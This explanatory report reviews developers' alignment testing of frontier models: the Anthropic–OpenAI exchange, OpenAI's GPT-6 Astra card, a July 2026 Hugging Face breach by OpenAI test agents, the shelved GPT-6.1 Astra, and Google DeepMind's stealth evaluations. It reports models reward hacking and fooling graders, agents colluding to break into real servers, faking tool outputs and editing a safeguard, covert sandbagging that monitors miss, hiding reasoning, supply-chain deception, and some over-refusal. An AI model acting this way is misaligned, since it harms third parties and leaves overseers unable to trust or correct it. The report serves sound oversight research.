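In June and early July 2025, before GPT-5 was available, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

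Anthropic used much the same automated audit as in its Claude 4 card, with 250 starting instructions and more than 1,000 long simulated conversations. It found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved in concerning ways in some scenarios. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. When a system prompt encouraged it, they gave detailed help with bomb-making and planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. All the models occasionally leaked information about apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest.

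o3's caution had a cost. It refused reasonable requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Several things limited the comparison. Anthropic could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning text, so it could not check OpenAI models' reasoning for plans missing from their answers. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work with that model's interface. It ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters and tested models through developer interfaces, so the results do not describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. As in the Claude 4 audit, Claude models also simulated the user and scored the transcripts, although the scoring model was not told which model it was scoring. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues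 prioritized broad impressions over precise comparisons.

The exchange is therefore better evidence about which problems exist than about whose models are safer. For example, o3 looked like the best behaved of OpenAI's four models in Anthropic's tests, but Apollo found it twice as deceptive as GPT-5. These findings are compatible because Anthropic never tested GPT-5 and the two sets of scenarios were different. But readers who saw only one of the findings would form quite different opinions of o3 depending on which one they saw.

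### The evidence for Astra's Critical cyber rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, on September 3, 2026. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said those safeguards had to cover malicious users and also unauthorized actions by the model itself, so a decision about a cyber capability depended partly on alignment.

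In the Astra card, OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort, on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated the score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded on 31.5% of attempts.

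OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack, with no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside company, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of its 226 realistic challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the improvement down by difficulty, with scores on the easy challenges rising from 14% to 63%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Since the threshold is about hardened targets, the rating seems to depend heavily on OpenAI's own browser and operating system experiments.

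Readers can see how OpenAI reached the rating, even if they disagree with it, because the card gives a definition, scored tasks, comparisons with an earlier model and a consequence.

### What the Astra card reports about alignment

The alignment section describes its tests in similar detail. OpenAI reports these results, among others, for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
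|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning, such as a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, without extra instructions on when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |

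Astra was also more honest about its own work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit deception, Sol misreported what it had done four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI removed a search tool the task needed and checked whether the model disclosed that it was missing. On a slightly updated version, Sol failed to disclose this 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%.

These differences are large, and OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, but it does not publish the pass mark or a limit for any of the rates in the table. It is unclear what would have changed if Astra had worked around warnings in 40% of runs instead of 19%.

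For its most realistic test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated misaligned behavior from 0 to 4, with 3 meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra had 34 cases at level 3 or above and Sol had 73. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

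In one case, a user asked Astra about duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a safeguard that was blocking a deployment.

OpenAI judged misalignment in this test by reading the model's chain of thought, and in other tests in the same card, Astra revealed less in its chain of thought than Sol did. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from misbehavior that had become harder to detect. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since monitors given only the models' actions were better at catching Astra than Sol, and the off-limits attacks in the hacking test would have been obvious from actions alone. OpenAI does not estimate the size of the effect.

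Astra also recognized tests more often, showing this in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had written that it might be a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. The check is sensible, but it only detects suspicions the model writes down.

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 tests in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models, and Astra falsified no data in any of them. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate for that prompt below about 0.015%. Apollo concluded that the low rates it found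 were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had so little time and because Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort.

OpenAI revised the card's alignment section six days after release. It added a warning that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored. The summary at the top of the card now includes a sentence about limits from evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page with nearly the same summary, does not include that sentence.

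### A chain of thought that is harder to monitor

In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that its main way of catching deception had become less reliable. To measure this, OpenAI has one model do a task while a second, the monitor, uses the first model's chain of thought to work out what it did. The score is the share of bad runs the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the monitor had little evidence.

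Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters or to think about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short chunk of text), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

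OpenAI tested whether monitoring could catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. It told the models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide what they were doing. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1% of the sandbagging on those coding tasks. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

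Possible sandbagging affects some ratings in the card more than others. It can't explain a high score, so it doesn't cast doubt on the Critical cyber rating. But OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement, partly because it scored under the relevant thresholds. A model that failed on purpose undetected could produce the same scores. The 2025 framework's answer to sandbagging was to overcome it or assume a conservative upper bound. OpenAI does something like this in its High-level biology tests, where it counts refusals as correct answers. For the Critical-level biology tests, it ran versions of Astra without the usual refusal training. These steps address open refusals but would not necessarily catch deliberate wrong answers.

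OpenAI did not find Astra sandbagging without being asked. Most of these results show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do, because the testers asked for the behavior. One result comes closer to showing a tendency. OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted target and mentioned that a monitor would be reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks included none. In the sandbagging test, however, Astra did not conceal what it was doing when OpenAI only mentioned a monitor.

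More reassuringly, the card reports that a monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the planted target. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard math problems secretly while writing software, the same kind of monitor detected it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the misbehavior it could conceal is probably limited to what it can do without much reasoning. But that limit is rising. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve math problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol, though it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

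Critics focused on the architecture. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, doubts this.

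OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. It justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model respects restrictions better than Sol did. That argument makes the alignment tests more important at a time when monitoring, one of the main tools for checking them, has become weaker.

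### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The least favorable alignment result in the Astra card came from the UK institute, which tested whether the model would attack outside software projects that nobody had asked it to touch. The institute put Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool, so Astra could not reach any real system.

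In some runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. According to OpenAI, this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

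On September 28, the institute (AISI) published its own account, reporting that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The card's account of these attacks does not compare Astra with earlier models, and the card's change log shows no update to that account after AISI's post.

OpenAI therefore disclosed the behavior but not the unfavorable comparison, which became public 25 days after the card. The safety overview does not mention the institute's finding. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, criticizes the launch announcement for the same omission. The announcement instead contrasted Astra's 0% rate of going beyond its authorized target with Sol's 48%.

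Astra looked much better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's hacking test but worse than earlier OpenAI models in the institute's. Differences between the scenarios may partly explain this, since OpenAI planted two forbidden services next to the assigned target, while the institute provided a whole simulated internet. Ability may also play a part. Attacks that involve false identities and patient trust-building take skill, and the earlier models may have attempted or completed fewer of them because they were worse at them. If so, the increase reflects some mixture of greater capability and greater willingness, which cannot be separated by comparing attack rates.

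The institute also questioned its own result because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly declared parts of their environment simulated before taking forbidden actions, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still attack a real network. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still testing how much that belief had influenced Astra.

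## The Hugging Face attack and the withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

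The targets in the Hugging Face attack were real, unlike those in the staged scenarios that system cards mostly describe. Both OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published long accounts of what the models did.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a capability evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a piece of software with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

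Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Agents stuck on such tasks started leaving messages for one another on an internal service for installing software, and then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. The agents eventually ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

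Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the period from July 7 to 13 for METR and Redwood Research. They estimated that:

- about 1,200 agents used the main message board
- those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face
- about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

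OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, fewer than 4% of them attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Either figure could appear in a system card as the rate of misbehavior. The higher one is probably more useful for judging the models' propensities, because it covers agents that had a clear opportunity to take part.

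The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. A test without impossible tasks might have shown very little of this behavior.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to ExploitGym in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, describing the behavior as reward hacking, in which agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

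Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

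The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so they could have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published on the same day as the technical report, acknowledges this and adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. It still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis.

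The difference in emphasis matters because the two motives call for different remedies. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by storing the answers more securely, but that would not help with agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool their grader. Fooling a grader is also closer to loss of control, since the grader is one way developers oversee their models.

According to both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to fool software. When Wijk and colleagues saw agents tamper with transcripts, the agents' stated reasons always concerned the automated scorer, never human reviewers. However, the investigators found an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description.

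Many agents also recognized that they were out of bounds. One agent wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI published, that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

### Whether the agents falsified their own records

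Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with the record of their actions, or around 50% under a looser definition. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made a tool return a false output, making it look as if one command had run when another had. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

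OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These claims may be compatible, because if an agent fakes a tool's output, the log can accurately record the false output without being altered. But someone reading that transcript could still be misled about what the agent did. This kind of deception is important for a company that judges alignment largely by reading transcripts, and OpenAI's wording makes it easy to overlook.

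### What OpenAI had reported before the attack

Earlier tests of GPT-5 had shown some of this behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5 card covered false claims about coding tasks that the model could not complete, and a later post by Apollo Research reported that GPT-5 often reasoned about how it would be graded. These results gave readers some reason to expect cheating on impossible hacking tasks.

The deception results for GPT-5, however, concerned a model acting alone, so they did not show how models would behave if hundreds of supposedly isolated agents found one another, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. The public learned only from the incident reports that agents had done this, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

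The incident reports also describe how the behavior developed during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that serious unauthorized communication between agents and probing of its infrastructure had both increased. Training had sometimes rewarded these behaviors. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

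OpenAI had never intended to release the internal model, so it had no launch at which to publish a system card. Release documents therefore covered at most the model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra included a test of whether models follow improper instructions on a message board, and Sol often did. The incident probably prompted that test, and a similar test before July might have given some warning.

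OpenAI had internal warnings. A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call responders advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders handling the response to the outage did not know how significant the message board was.

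Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote in that report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but used "should have" in its shorter account.

### How much the incident reports can establish

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In a new test based on ExploitGym, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not give the starting rate or the number of runs. A hundredfold drop from 700 agents would leave seven. Seven agents would have found it much harder to pool their work, but one successful intruder may be enough to do serious damage.

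OpenAI also calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors were not running on these tests in July. The calculation may be too favorable, because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it improved its monitoring for this kind of behavior.

For the outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions. They had no access to the internal model and could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled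 them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it withheld some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. They stated that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. Their account is still much better evidence than OpenAI's alone, particularly on motive, where it complicates the company's explanation.

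### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's behavior. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the decision followed internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company withheld the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said the model also didn't quite meet the bar in how it told users about the work it had done.

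The claim that the model was deceptive is harder to trace. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always describe its actions accurately. Rai attributes the word "deceptive" to OpenAI, while The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* attributes the finding to the Wall Street Journal's report. Jain's quoted words are milder and could describe either a careless summary or a lie. The Free Press Journal also mentions other, unnamed reports that the model tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

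Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The coverage gives neither their names nor any scores. Some articles include figures, but for a different model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports simulated attacks on open-source software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the 29.2% in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, but a hurried reader could mistake the figure for the result that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

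Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behavior. OpenAI had also trained the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. Persistence keeps a model from giving up on a difficult bug, but a model with too much of it may break into another company's servers before it reports that a task is impossible. Customers want more persistence, so this problem is likely to recur in later models.

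The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that alignment results can stop a release at OpenAI, and it fits the company's 2025 promise to block launches over bad behavior. It is less clear that OpenAI would do the same when it had more to lose. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so the company presumably lost less by holding back an upgrade than it would have by holding back a first release. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

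It is also unclear what standard OpenAI applied. Jain's comparison with the previous version suggests that OpenAI may have asked whether the model was worse than its predecessor, either in addition to applying a fixed limit or instead of it. That would fit the release of GPT-6 Astra, which still sometimes worked around warnings but did so much less often than Sol. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last can still let a bad rate persist from one model to the next.

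### Training pauses and new rules

OpenAI also interrupted training several times in 2026. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28.

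Another pause followed an incident on September 20. Mint reports that an agent in training, meant to stay offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered its most severe alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The detection was fast, but the shutdown looks slow by that standard, unless OpenAI classed this alert as less severe. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

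These pauses were responses to what agents had done and, in August, also to a possible capability threshold. In the technical report, OpenAI committed to setting thresholds for misalignment during training. These would determine whether it contains a model immediately, corrects the problem during the run or waits until the next run. Alignment results could then matter much earlier than a release decision, but the report does not give the thresholds.

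*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new requirements that the company had introduced by November 18. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its public release. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and it has started to use safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is unclear how many of these requirements belong to a revised framework, or how much misbehavior would make a model fail a review.

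David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in October, doubts that rules are enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the deeper problem is their culture. His criticism carries some weight because he knew how OpenAI produced its system cards, but it is about the company as a whole and does not show that a particular result was wrong.

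### Models that never get a system card

OpenAI may never publish a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra. It said in its November post that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so a later release is possible. Neither SB 53's transparency report nor the EU Code's Model Report is due until the model is released.

Withholding models can make a developer's public record look better than the full set of models it builds. Suppose a company trains five models that deceive their testers in 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 12% of runs, and withholds the two that exceed 5%. The average rate is 2% for the three models with published system cards, but 5.2% for all five. The company has acted responsibly by withholding the worst two, but outsiders have less information about what its training methods tend to produce. The company may also still be using those two models internally.

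Reports that do not depend on a release can fill part of this gap. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six reports from the previous six months. OpenAI still decides what to disclose. Platformer also notes that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack, and that it let the outside researchers in voluntarily. According to The Decoder, METR wants a more regular process in which companies log every such incident and independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

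## Google DeepMind's tests of whether Gemini could deceive its overseers

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has mainly tested whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried. Until October 2026, its model documentation contained little about how often its models actually deceived their overseers. The focus on ability rests on the argument that a model that can't scheme without getting caught is safe in this respect, even if it is inclined to scheme. Google used this argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but in October 2026 it could no longer rely on it fully for Gemini 4 Argon.

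### How the framework defines the danger

Google's safety framework centers on Critical Capability Levels. Each one describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. For misalignment, the capability is instrumental reasoning, the ability to work against oversight in pursuit of a goal. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives two levels:

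- **Level 1.** The model has enough situational awareness (using details of its own deployment) and stealth (getting around basic oversight) that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.
- **Level 2.** Google cannot detect or rule out that danger even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its reasoning text.

A Level 1 model might fool staff who look only at its finished work, while a Level 2 model might also fool a monitor that reads its chain of thought.

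The February 2025 version of the framework treated this danger as "deceptive alignment", according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that Version 3.0, published on September 22, 2025, covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations. This is close to the EU Code's definition of loss of control, but the Code may not have prompted the change.

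In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the misalignment levels were exploratory and "intended for illustration only". Google set explicit risk acceptance criteria, or rules for deciding whether the remaining risk was low enough, for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, but not for misalignment. If a model had reached Level 1, the framework would not have settled whether Google could release it.

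Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, replaced both levels with a single "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". Its definition repeats Level 1 almost word for word, but tracked levels are for harm that is "significant but not severe", so the same ability is now in a less serious class. Severe misalignment risk now falls under the levels for machine learning research. One of these requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost as the team.

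Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company for sensitive work such as automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. Some of Google's strongest commitments apply only at critical levels. These include writing a safety case and aiming to inform governments when a model poses a material risk to public safety that Google has not mitigated.

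*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, described the update as an improvement overall and highlighted the tracked levels. However, the framework no longer has a level for a model that can evade monitoring of its reasoning. Google can still consider that possibility when it assesses the remaining risk.

### The argument from inability

Google's argument comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). The paper's threat model covers three ways a scheming model could do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and sabotaging decisions. The argument then has three steps:

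1. To do severe harm in any of these ways, a model needs basic situational awareness and also stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, roughly the 95th percentile.
2. A model with both abilities would succeed on tests designed to measure them.
3. The model under test does not succeed, so it is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

A schemer needs both abilities, so showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out scheming. The result should also depend less on the prompt than a propensity result does, because rewording the prompt can more easily change what a model tends to do than give it a new skill.

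Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. If a model fails all 50, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Such rare successes would do little to weaken this argument if failed attempts alerted the model's overseers, because a model caught 95% of the time would be a poor schemer. But if nobody noticed the failures, the model could keep trying.

The argument covers only severe harm, so it does not show that a model is honest with its users. It also remains open to the external reviewers' objection that severe harm may not require such exceptional stealth.

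Even if every step is sound, the argument stops working once a model has the skills, and Google built this limit into version 3.1. Below the tracked level, it considers the misalignment risk acceptable because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. At the tracked level, Google can accept the risk in either of two ways:

- It judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, taking into account factors such as the model's propensities.
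- It judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would create a material risk.

Under the second option, evidence about propensities could alone be enough for Google to accept the misalignment risk. That option is not available at the critical levels for automated AI research, where Google must also rely on safeguards. The framework does not specify which propensities count, how Google must test them, or what rate of deception would be too high.

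### Gemini 2.5 and its late documentation

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 included tests of stealth and situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues ran the same kind of tests on several frontier models, including versions of Gemini 2.5, and found no concerning level of either ability.

The public did not have this evidence when Google launched the model. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. Critics argued that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google stated in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and would publish the next once the 2.5 series was generally available.

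Under that policy, people could use a preview before Google published the detailed evidence that the model lacked the skills to scheme. Google may have run the tests before the launch, but outsiders could not check this. The card Google later published was also fairly short. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reported that the card had 17 pages, including eight on frontier risks and half a page on tests by outsiders. More detail on stealth was available only in the separate 45-page research paper.

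In tests of cyber risk, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level as a warning. Google then confirmed that the model had not reached the critical level.

### Gemini 3 Pro's scores

The Gemini 3 Pro report describes one task of each kind in some detail. In a stealth challenge called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is unlikely to get caught.

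In a situational awareness challenge called Max Tokens, the model's settings limit how much it can write at once, and the task requires more. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own settings file.

| Area | Tests | Result | What counts as solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 11 challenges | 3 solved | Not given in the report |
| Stealth | 4 challenges | 1 solved | Not given in the report |
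| Cyber, single hard tasks | 12 challenges | 11 solved (6 for Gemini 2.5 models) | At least one success in 75 attempts |
| Cyber, complete attacks | 13 challenges | None solved | Completing the attack from start to finish |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Written questions, expert red-teaming, outside tests | Some time savings, but not enough detail or novelty to help most attackers | Expert judgment |

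Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either level of instrumental reasoning. The model failed most of the tests, solving 3 of 11 challenges in one set and 1 of 4 in the other. Google does not give the number a model would have to solve to reach either level, so readers cannot tell how close it came. Google also refers to five stealth challenges in one part of the report and four in another, without explaining the difference. It ran these tests on an earlier version of the model, which it judged similar enough to the final one.

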